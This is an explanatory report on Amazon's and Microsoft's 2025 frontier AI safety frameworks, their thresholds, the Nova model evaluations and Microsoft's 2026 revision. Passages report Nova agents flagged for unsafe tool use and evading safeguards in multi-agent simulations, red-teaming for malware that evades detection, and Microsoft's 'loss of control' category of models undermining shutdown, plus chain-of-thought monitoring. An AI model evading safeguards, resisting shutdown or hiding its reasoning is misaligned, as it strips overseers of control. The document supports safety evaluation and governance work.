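# Amazon's and Microsoft's February 2025 frontier safety frameworks: what they promise and how they were received

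## The Seoul promise and the Paris deadline

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework are company policies on severe risks from artificial intelligence. Each describes which abilities would make the company's own AI models dangerous, how the company tests for those abilities, and what it does if a test finds one. The companies published the frameworks in February 2025, around the opening of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Both frameworks stem from a voluntary promise that Amazon, Microsoft and fourteen other companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

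### Frontier models and if-then rules

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The Seoul promise applies only to frontier AI, which it defines somewhat more narrowly. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text that the signatories agreed to, describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, this excludes a model slightly behind the best ones, so a company that trails the field could sign and then argue that it has very little to do.

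A safety framework is a company's public policy for finding and managing severe risks from its frontier models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company tried it out that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR says such a policy is meant to keep risks "at an acceptable level", and adds in a footnote that there is no consensus on what that level is.

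Most frameworks rest on a conditional rule: if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place before release. X is a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability. One of Amazon's thresholds is the ability to coach someone without expertise until that person could reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If tests show that a new model could do this, Amazon promises not to release it publicly until further tests show that its safeguards adequately reduce the risk, for instance by preventing malicious users from reliably eliciting the ability.

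The same threshold also depends on "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what other available tools and information already give. A model that only repeats a public textbook provides none. Researchers can measure uplift with a controlled trial that compares how well one group does a task with the model and another does it without. The result depends heavily on what the second group may use. Microsoft counts other developers' open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, among the tools already available, so by this measure the same model provides less uplift as those models improve.

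*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to write the rule down before any model has crossed the threshold. Older high-risk industries learned much of their safety practice from accidents, but some AI harms could be too large or too permanent to learn from that way. Capabilities can also improve quickly and unpredictably, before anyone has built adequate safeguards. And if a limit is written down, people can see when a company later loosens it.

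Their ideal is much more demanding than Amazon's example. A company would first set its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, expressed as a harm and its probability. It would then choose a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once that sign appears. Finally, it would model how harm could come about, to show that meeting the standard keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance. If it could not meet the standard, it would pause development or deployment. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had outlined a simpler version in October 2023, in which companies set thresholds in advance, specify mitigations for each one, and are ready to pause if the mitigations are missing.

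### What the companies signed

The AI Seoul Summit opened on 21 May 2024, six months after the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in England. That day, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, said it was important for companies to be transparent about how they manage frontier risks and to honour their global commitments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that frameworks would have to keep pace with science and society's expectations.

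The commitments consist of eight numbered paragraphs. In the first, companies promise to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise to consider the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it, and how well its safeguards work.

The agreement centres on its paragraph about thresholds. Companies undertake to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to check whether a model has crossed one and to monitor how close it is. They should explain how they arrived at the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. "Trusted actors", including the company's home government where appropriate, should have input into the thresholds. Signatories may base a threshold on capabilities, estimates of risk,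 existing safeguards or the deployment context; Amazon and Microsoft both chose capabilities. A note at the end of the text reads, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This is the closest the document comes to a standard of precision, and it leaves open who should be able to make that assessment.

Companies also explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, both to the model's behaviour and to the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. (Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's protections.) They set out explicit procedures for a model that reaches a threshold, and may develop and deploy it further only if they themselves assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Including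 development matters because someone could steal a dangerous model that its developer never released.

The remaining paragraphs commit companies to keep investing in their methods, assign roles and resources internally, and report publicly on how they carry out the commitments. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society, but they should still share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. In the last paragraph, companies commit to explaining how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the framework. On a literal reading, a company could meet this commitment by explaining that no outsider does.

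The only item with a deadline was "a safety framework focused on severe risks", which the signatories were to publish by the next summit, in France. The final paragraph treats that framework as covering the first six commitments, so the thresholds, the method of assessment, the safeguards, the procedure for a breach and the internal lines of responsibility were all due by then. A further list of good practices, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protection against insider threats and labels for AI-generated images and sound, had no deadline. Companies could also change their approach later if they made the change public and gave reasons.

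The text sets no penalty for a company that misses the date or breaks the promise, and it names no body to check compliance. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). Some who welcomed the commitments treated them as a beginning. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the International AI Safety Report, said in the government's announcement that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

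Stelling and colleagues point to two laws that refer to safety frameworks, though the duties below did not yet apply in February 2025. Developers can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice that obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

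### The days before Paris

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives that day as the deadline, as does The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit that tracked the signatories.

Microsoft marked its document "Version 1 (February 2025)", and the change log gives the date as 8 February, a Saturday. The 8 is in square brackets, which drafters often put around details they still have to confirm, so the exact day is slightly uncertain. The framework was certainly public a week after the summit, when Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's delegation to Paris, mentioned it briefly in *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit* as one example of a laboratory applying its own internal governance.

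The best evidence for when Amazon published its framework is a file name. The link in METR's March 2025 survey ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which suggests a final draft on 7 February and a last revision on Sunday the 9th. Those dates would show when the document was saved, not when Amazon posted it. Amazon's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety* says only that the company published the framework "earlier this year", consistent with its endorsement of the Seoul commitments. No known launch announcement from either company gives the exact day. Both documents probably went online over the weekend before the summit or very close to it, but for Amazon's the only certainty is that it was online by the time of METR's survey in March.

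Other companies were publishing frameworks too. By September 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so, and thirteen other companies had signalled that they would by February, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Google DeepMind published a revised version on 4 February, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). Meta released its first framework the same week, as the advocacy group Center for AI Policy noted at the time in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*. The file name of Cohere's framework is also dated February 2025, and that of the xAI draft METR linked in March is dated 20 February, ten days after the summit opened.

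Companies were still joining as the deadline approached. On 7 February the UK government added Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI to its list of signatories (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index of companies' published policies, shows which signatories have released one.

| | Signed in May 2024 | Added by February 2025 |
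|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung Electronics | |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on devices. Mistral, from the summit's host country, was among those that published nothing. Little changed afterwards. METR still counted twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025, and Stelling and colleagues list the same six without one. Amazon and Microsoft therefore belong to the majority that met the minimal requirement of producing a framework, which eight of the twenty signatories did not. This does not establish whether the two frameworks contained everything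 the Seoul text called for.

### Why so late, and for which models

Both companies used nearly all of the almost nine months they had, and neither is known to have explained why. Amazon thanks METR for feedback during drafting, and Microsoft credits internal and external experts with advice on its list of dangerous capabilities, so both consulted outsiders before publishing, but neither says when the work began. The cluster of releases in early February is consistent with companies working towards a common deadline, the summit, but the dates alone don't show whether the process was long and careful or hurried.

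Both companies also had earlier safety work to build on. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked developers under what conditions they would consider it unsafe to keep deploying a model. Amazon's reply, *AI Safety Summit*, called reliable measurement of frontier capabilities "an evolving science" and described a risk-based evaluation of Titan, the company's models at the time. Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with OpenAI, to review frontier models before release.

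That board reflects Microsoft's unusual position, since its best-known AI offering was access to OpenAI's models, sold through its Azure cloud. In July 2023 Microsoft (2023) promised to refer Azure customers to OpenAI's own red-teaming results for those models, and to hire independent testers for highly capable models that it "may train itself in the future". By 2025 it also had its own Phi models, which it reviewed internally alongside the OpenAI service, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach*. Much of its framework was therefore a plan for future models.

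Amazon had a more direct stake as a developer. It sold its own Nova models through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, and credited them with "frontier intelligence" in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a set of answers for an international reporting scheme. But Bedrock also carried other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude.

Amazon limits its central promise to frontier models "developed by Amazon", and Microsoft refers to assessing "Microsoft's most advanced AI models". The thresholds for Claude on Amazon's Bedrock, or for an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure, therefore came mainly from Anthropic's or OpenAI's own framework.

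## How Amazon's framework works and how it has been applied

Amazon's framework is eight pages long. The first five describe what happens to a new model before release, and the last three are an appendix on security. Amazon tests the model for three dangerous capabilities, adds safeguards if it finds one, and tests again to see whether the safeguards work. Senior executives then decide whether to release the model.

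### The three thresholds

Amazon sets one threshold in each of three domains. To reach the CBRN threshold, a model must be able to coach a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. It must meet every part of that definition, so a model that helped a trained biologist make a more dangerous pathogen would stay below the threshold, as would one that could guide a beginner through production but not deployment.

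A model reaches the threshold for offensive cyber operations if it would let "a moderately skilled actor", for example someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field, both discover "new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automate exploiting them. As with CBRN weapons, only uplift beyond publicly available research and tools counts.

An AI would meet the threshold for automated AI research by "replacing human researchers and fully automating" the process of creating and releasing frontier models that would pose severe risks. Amazon is concerned that automated research could lead sooner to models with greater CBRN or cyber capabilities. The threshold is very high, since an AI that did 90% of a laboratory's research and left the rest to people would not meet it, even though it could speed up the work enormously.

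Amazon sets a single threshold for each domain, while Microsoft grades each capability on several levels. Amazon does not commit to extra measures for a model that comes close to a threshold.

### How Amazon tests a model

Amazon starts with a "maximal capability evaluation", which is meant to find the most the model can do in the three domains. This depends on elicitation, which means prompting, tuning or equipping the model to bring out its full capabilities. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and runs a "safeguards evaluation" to check that they reduce the risk enough. To keep the two results distinct, the capability test has to measure what the model could do without its refusals and filters, since a determined attacker may get around them.

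Amazon promises to run evaluations during training and before deployment, and to repeat them before any major update that could meaningfully improve a released model's capabilities. It uses automated benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that software can score), red teaming by its own experts and outside specialists, and uplift studies. It expects that one evaluation will usually not be enough to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and wants tests "as closely correlated to the Critical Capability Thresholds as possible". But it doesn't specify what score would mean a model has reached a threshold, so the decision depends on judgement.

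### Safeguards and the release decision

Amazon's safety measures are fairly standard. It removes dangerous material from the training data, trains its models to behave safely, and uses filters to check users' prompts and the models' answers. It also tries to make its models resistant to malicious fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further to undo its safety training. It has procedures for handling reported incidents. Amazon presents these measures as examples of its current practice and does not say what further measures it would add if a model reached a given threshold.

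The security appendix is much more concrete. It describes servers that no human operator can log into, encrypted storage for model data, hardware tokens for staff logins, a rule that two people must approve every code change, background checks, and a network of decoy systems that records attackers' behaviour. Most of these measures protect Amazon's whole business. Amazon calls them a baseline for the "more advanced security approaches" it is developing for models at the thresholds, but doesn't say what those approaches are.

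If an evaluation shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the testing team reports it to the senior vice president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership reviews the plan for safeguards, including how Amazon will measure them, and must approve the safeguards before deployment. It also reviews the results of evaluating the safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision". Amazon gives no outside body a vote in these decisions. It promises to revisit the framework at least once a year and to update it "as necessary".

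Amazon's central promise is that a model that crosses a threshold "will not be publicly deployed without appropriate risk mitigation measures". Elsewhere Amazon writes only "deploy", without defining the word, so it is unclear whether the promise restricts use inside the company. The promise covers only Amazon's own models and does not commit the company to stop developing one that crosses a threshold, although the Seoul text included development. Amazon could keep training such a model while it looked for safeguards. This gap matters most for automated AI research, since a model could do that work inside Amazon long before any public release.

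### The Nova evaluations

Amazon's Responsible AI team has evaluated two models under the framework and concluded that both were below all three thresholds. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi, et al., 2025), published in July 2025, covers what was then Amazon's most capable model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli, et al., 2026), published on 27 January 2026, covers a model from the next generation.

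The January paper compares both models with Nova Pro, an earlier and weaker one:

| Benchmark | Task | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | The same for chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Fix an error in a laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench | Find and correct mistakes in biology protocols, in free text | 11% | 23% | 24% |
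| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshoot complex virology work | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Cybench, unguided | Hacking challenges | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cybench, guided | The same, with structured help | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

**CBRN weapons.** The newer models knew only a little more than Nova Pro but were much better at laboratory procedure. Both scored higher on the virology test than expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% even with internet access. Krishna and colleagues don't remark on this. Answering troubleshooting questions is still far from helping a beginner make a weapon, and Amazon turned to a contractor, Nemesys Insights, for evidence on whether the models could do that.

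For Nova Premier, Nemesys chose 120 biology prompts that might indicate uplift, and three experts scored each answer without seeing the others' scores. The model refused 17% of the prompts outright and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely not answer. Krishna and colleagues put the failure rate on such prompts at 61%. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to breach the threshold for biological threats.

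This was a useful warning but a weak test of the threshold. It did not compare how people performed a task with and without the model, so it was not an uplift study as Amazon defines the term. The prompts also covered only biology.

Nemesys's study of Nova 2 Lite was much larger, with nearly 800 participants. It placed the model below the overall CBRN threshold but found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, where the model's help improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. These results are compatible because a better plan is still far from a weapon that a beginner could reliably build and use. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring on the relevant topics, although the framework did not require it to act on a result below the threshold. The January paper doesn't report the size of the uplift or how Nemesys divided the participants,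 so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to the threshold. It also reports no test of the added filters.

**Offensive cyber operations.** Cybench has 40 challenges, so Nova Premier's scores correspond to solving one without guidance and three with it, no better than Nova Pro. Nova 2 Lite's scores correspond to four and six. Krishna and colleagues call this a 7.5% improvement, by which they mean 7.5 percentage points. Nova 2 Lite solved four times as many challenges as Nova Premier without guidance and twice as many with it. Most of the gains were on the easier challenges.

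A more serious problem is that the Nova Premier scores may understate what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards, which is what a maximal capability evaluation should measure. In one challenge, the model worked out how to get a command past a restricted Python program, but content filters stopped it before it wrote the final exploit. Krishna and colleagues suggest that its unfinished attempts at the cryptographic puzzles probably reflected "alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge".

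Amazon's internal security team also tried to get Nova Premier to write malware that security software would miss, and to find flaws in old, unpatched versions of open-source programs. The team passed the model largely because refusals and filters blocked the dangerous requests, so this result too is evidence more about safeguards than about capability.

The tests of Nova 2 Lite were more realistic. Red teams connected the model to practice networks from Hack The Box, a platform for security training. They first let it work alone, then gave it more context where it failed, and finally had it assist a person. They saw only a marginal improvement, which was in cloud security and "within 10% of human baseline". They concluded that the model would not give a moderately skilled attacker the uplift the threshold describes. Neither paper names an outside reviewer for the cyber results.

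Amazon tested whether Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite could automate AI research by giving them tasks from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. One task is to repair a language model with a damaged embedding layer, the part that turns words into numbers. Nova Premier inferred much of the model's structure from error messages, but its submission crashed when Amazon tried to score it. Nova 2 Lite also failed, because it copied in weights of the wrong dimensions. On another task, Nova 2 Lite experimented with designs for a model but overlooked the need to train one.

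METR re-scored Nova Premier's submissions on six tasks and found that each either did not work or was materially worse than a reference solution. It saw no sign that refusals made the model look less capable than it was, and thought better prompting or modest fine-tuning would probably not change the conclusion. This is the best-supported result in either paper, partly because the threshold is so high.

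Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model worked together or competed. AI judges flagged behaviour such as unsafe tool use or evasion of safeguards in 32.2% of Nova Premier's agents, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro's. Amazon attributed the increase to more complex interactions and said that nothing crossed a threshold. The relevant threshold concerns whether a model can replace researchers, so bad behaviour alone would not cross it. METR found no sabotage or deception in the logs it reviewed, but noted that filters had been active and recommended repeating some of the tests with them switched off.

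For Nova 2 Lite, METR relied mainly on transcripts and scores Amazon supplied, along with information to help rule out severe under-elicitation and put an upper limit on how long Amazon might have used the model internally before release. In the January paper, Amazon writes that external reviewers "concur that the model is safe for public release". In the statement printed there, METR makes only the narrower claim that the model does not cross the threshold for automated AI research.

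### What Amazon disclosed at launch

In the framework, Amazon promises to publish information about a model's safety and security evaluation "in connection with the launch", for instance in the model's documentation. It published a technical report on Nova Premier on 30 April 2025, the day of the launch (Amazon, 2025). The report names the main benchmarks and the outside assessors, and states for each domain that the model is below the threshold. It gives detailed scores for mathematics, coding and other general abilities, but none for the tests under the framework.

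Those scores came with the July paper, more than two months later, as did the 44 answers that the model should not have given, Nemesys's "necessary but not sufficient" finding and METR's caveat about the filters. In the launch report, Amazon had said only that deploying the model "does not pose an elevated security risk" in the CBRN and cyber domains. Amazon arguably kept its promise, since a short summary is still information about the evaluation, but customers in May had no way to check that summary.

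The gap was similar for the next model, Nova 2 Lite. AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite*, an assessment of Amazon's training-data summary for the model, dates the model's release to 2 December 2025, eight weeks before the January paper. At launch, Amazon described the Nova 2 family as having "integrated safety measures and Responsible AI guardrails".

### Revisions and newer models

No revised version of the framework has been found. In December 2025, METR's index had a "last updated" entry for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but not for Amazon. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (October 2025) relies on the framework throughout without mentioning a revision, and the Nova 2 Lite paper still cites the February 2025 file. The first yearly review was due in February 2026. Amazon may have done it and decided to change nothing, which the framework's wording allows.

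No separate Amazon framework for California or EU law has surfaced either. California's SB-53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to *California SB 53*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and places additional duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Amazon easily meets the revenue threshold, but it is harder to tell whether it meets the computing threshold, because neither the Nova Premier launch report nor the two evaluation papers give the computing power used in training. If Amazon signed the EU's code of practice, the AI Office could hold a version of its framework that is not public.

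No known Amazon publication reports that a later Nova model reached a threshold. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon is retiring Nova Premier and most other Nova models to concentrate on a single frontier model. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a model for software engineering and long tasks that it carries out on its own. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Herrera (2026) in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*, and its weights are open, so customers can download and modify it.

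The Nova results are weak evidence about Ergo. At launch, Nova Premier solved 42.4% of the problems on a standard programming benchmark, compared with 62.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Amazon's own held-out tasks, Ergo beats the previous generation of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic but is well behind the current generation.

Open weights also remove much of the protection described in the framework. Someone running Ergo on their own hardware can leave out Amazon's filters and monitoring, and Amazon no longer has to keep the weights secret. The remaining protections are the choice of training data, the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and its resistance to fine-tuning. Tests with the filters on, like some that Amazon ran on Nova Premier, would therefore reveal little about the risk from Ergo. It is unclear whether Amazon published an evaluation of Ergo under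 the framework when it released the weights.

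## How Microsoft's framework works and how it was revised

Microsoft first screens its models for unusual general ability, and only the models that stand out go on to tests for dangerous capabilities. Those tests end in a rating of low, medium, high or critical risk, which determines the safeguards. In the first version of the framework, Microsoft tracked three capabilities: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and "advanced autonomy", meaning the ability to complete expert-level tasks, including AI research, without human help.

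Suppose Microsoft uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model, M, that can do several days of software work unaided. The February 2025 version of the framework would apply to M as follows.

### Screening

Microsoft calls the first stage a leading indicator assessment and requires it for any model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to pre-train (the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text). Computing power is an imperfect guide to performance, so the rule also covers any model that a Microsoft team is optimising for frontier capabilities or that Microsoft expects may have them. M's computing power alone is enough to require the assessment.

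The screening uses benchmarks for six general abilities: general reasoning; scientific and mathematical reasoning; reasoning over long texts; spatial understanding; autonomy, planning and tool use; and advanced software engineering. Microsoft regards these abilities, which are not dangerous in themselves, as precursors of the capabilities it tracks. It chooses benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, so that better models can score higher. It runs them during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment, and then at least every six months, since new tools and fine-tuning can make an old model more capable.

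M goes on to the second stage only if it shows "frontier capabilities", which Microsoft defines in a footnote as either a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities or better than frontier performance in most of them. A model that merely equalled the best competitor in all six would not qualify, even if the competitor had found its own model dangerous and locked it down. M qualifies because it is far ahead of every other model in software engineering.

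### The deeper assessment and the four levels

In the second stage, Microsoft tests directly for the three tracked capabilities. Testers record their methods, their results and any doubts about the test's validity, and they bring in outside experts "as appropriate". They also try to draw out the model's full capabilities. For M, they might fine-tune it on long programming projects, connect it to the best available tools and let several copies work together. Microsoft says this effort should reflect the resources of the people who might misuse the model, so testers should do more when the threat comes from a well-funded group than when it comes from a lone amateur.

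Microsoft then makes what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which considers factors outside the model, such as protections in the surrounding system and in society. It also considers the model's uplift over existing tools. Based on this assessment, it gives each capability a "pre-mitigation" rating of the risk before safeguards.

The levels for advanced autonomy are the most concrete, because most of them refer to how long a person would need for the same work:

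| Level | What the model can do on its own |
|---|---|
| Low | A small number of basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person under an hour |
| Medium | More complex tasks, including software tasks worth a few hours of human work, but a person must step in when complex errors occur or the operating environment changes |
| High | A range of general tasks worth several days of human work, correcting complex errors itself; or the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of human experts |
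| Critical | The whole AI research and development pipeline, at a fraction of the cost of human labour, greatly speeding up that research |

This scale has a gap between medium and high, as M shows. Several days of unaided software work is clearly beyond medium, but high requires either a range of general tasks or expert performance on nearly all coding tasks. A model that was excellent at long web projects and mediocre at everything else would fit neither description, and Microsoft would have to decide which was closer. If the testers find that M matches experts on nearly all coding tasks, it is high. Only the critical level resembles Amazon's single threshold for automated AI research.

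For CBRN weapons, the risk levels depend on whom the model helps and what kind of threat it helps them with. A model is rated low if it refuses to answer or gives only public information, and medium if it gives some help to someone with a PhD in a related field who is developing a known threat. It is rated high if it gives that expert meaningful uplift towards a novel threat, or gives someone with a general scientific education meaningful uplift towards a known one. It is rated critical if it helps with highly dangerous novel threats, or makes a known threat much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver. That last case is close to Amazon's CBRN threshold, so Microsoft's safeguards should start one level earlier. Since a refusal counts as low, Microsoft's testers, like Amazon's, have to get past the model's refusals.

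On the cyber scale, a model is rated low if it can collect public information, medium if it can partly automate simple phishing and similar attacks, and high if it gives attackers of low to medium skill meaningful uplift towards highly destructive attacks. It is rated critical if it helps a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or lets well-resourced experts defeat hardened targets in new ways. The top two levels overlap, since a model that helped a beginner find and exploit an unknown flaw in a power grid's software would seem to fit both.

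### Safeguards, pause and sign-off

Any model that enters the screening gets baseline security, so M's weights have some protection before anyone knows how dangerous M is. M's high rating then requires security that can withstand "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". Microsoft's examples are encrypting the weights, allowing only core research, safety and security staff to access them, layering controls in case some fail, and having red teams try to steal the weights. The standard doesn't mention foreign intelligence services. For critical models, Microsoft promises its highest level of security but concedes that the methods need more work. The requirements would "likely" include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights.

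The level of security depends on the rating before safeguards, since M's refusals would not stop a thief who had its weights.

Microsoft also has to reduce the model's risk to low or medium before release. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor customers for abuse, publish guidance on the model's limits, and release it first to a small group of trusted users. It then rates the model again.

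This works better for weapons than for autonomy. A model that reliably refuses to discuss nerve agents fits the description of low CBRN risk. But customers would buy M for the same ability that makes it dangerous, so making it refuse long projects would ruin the product. Microsoft could require a person to approve each stage of M's work, but M still wouldn't fit the description of medium risk, which is a model that needs human help with complex errors. Microsoft could perhaps use the holistic assessment to justify a medium rating, though it doesn't explain how this would work for autonomy.

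Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", until safeguards can address the risk. This promise is stronger than Amazon's, which doesn't mention stopping development, but Microsoft decides for itself whether its mitigations are sufficient.

If the second rating is low or medium, M's case goes to the Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. Anyone recommending release must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow safe deployment. All three must hold, so large commercial benefits should not be able to offset a high rating. The officers also judge whether staff tried in good faith to find the model's full capabilities. The framework is subject to internal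 audit and board oversight, but no outsider votes on release. Microsoft says it will publish the model's risk classification and relevant evaluations, except for details that could increase risk or are commercially sensitive.

### The February 2026 revision

Microsoft published a revised framework a year later. The threshold tables for the original three capabilities, the security standards for high and critical models, the pause and the sign-off all survived unchanged. The main differences are these:

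| | February 2025 | February 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | CBRN, cyber, autonomy | Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, without thresholds | Tighter, but incomplete |
| Models screened | Above 10^26 FLOP, or aimed at or expected to have frontier capabilities | Models covered by frontier AI laws, and some fine-tuned models | Mixed |
| Timing of screening | During and after pre-training, before deployment, every six months | Adds a test after post-training | Tighter |
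| "Frontier capabilities" | Defined in a footnote | Phrase kept, definition gone | More discretion |
| Risk modelling | No method given | Scenarios, threat actors and technical bottlenecks for each capability | Tighter |
| Outside evaluators | "As appropriate" | Staff independent of the model's developers decide; Microsoft discloses the involvement "where applicable" | Tighter |
| Repeat of deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to the model's risk profile | Looser |
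| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Named as an option | Not mentioned | Looser |
| Serious incidents | Reporting channels and remedies | Adds investigations, and reports to regulators and affected customers as appropriate | Tighter |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Looser |
| Publishing revisions | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days if material | Tighter |

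In the change log, Microsoft attributes the update to the EU's code of practice, California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act. It says it changed the scope to match these rules and the review schedule to match "regulatory obligations". It cites "emerging industry standards" as the reason for repeating the deeper assessment less often, but doesn't name any. Microsoft doesn't mention the missing definition or chain-of-thought monitoring in the log. The only entry that could cover them is "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency", though deleting a definition makes a document less clear.

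It is hard to say whether the revision widened or narrowed the framework's scope overall. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Microsoft's old threshold, so the new rule should cover some smaller models. Microsoft also now screens any model, its own or another developer's, that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power used for the base model. But it has dropped the rule that covered a model just because Microsoft expected it to be exceptional. An unusually efficient model could therefore go unscreened if the laws didn't cover it, and a future change to those laws could narrow the framework's scope even if Microsoft didn't revise the text.

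Removing the definition of frontier capabilities could make the framework stricter or looser. Microsoft can now send a model that only matches its competitors' models to the deeper assessment, which the old footnote did not require, but it can also choose not to. Outsiders no longer have the one test they could have used to check that decision.

The new schedule for deeper assessments more clearly weakens the framework. Suppose M has been on sale for a year and customers have found better ways to combine it with other tools. Under the first version, Microsoft would have repeated the tests for dangerous capabilities at least once by then. Under the second, it would repeat them only if it judged that the deployed model's risk profile had materially changed. The general screening continues every six months and might catch the improvement, but it relies mainly on benchmarks for general ability.

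A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Automated monitoring of that text can sometimes reveal a plan that isn't visible in the final answer. Microsoft had said only that it used this monitoring "as appropriate", so the deletion removes a modest promise and doesn't show that Microsoft stopped the practice.

The omission is odd given the new category of loss of control, which Microsoft defines as a model's ability to undermine human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. It defines harmful manipulation as the ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". For both, Microsoft says it is still researching how to test models before release and how much risk to accept. Without thresholds, it has no stated basis for giving a model the high rating in either category that would trigger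 stronger security and the requirement to reduce the risk. The pause could still apply, since it covers any risk that Microsoft identifies and can't sufficiently mitigate.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that forbids its in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Rules like these describe how a model should behave, whereas a threshold would have to specify how much ability to evade control is too much, whether or not the model normally uses it.

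### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft has released several models of its own under the name MAI, but no public low-to-critical rating has surfaced for any of them.

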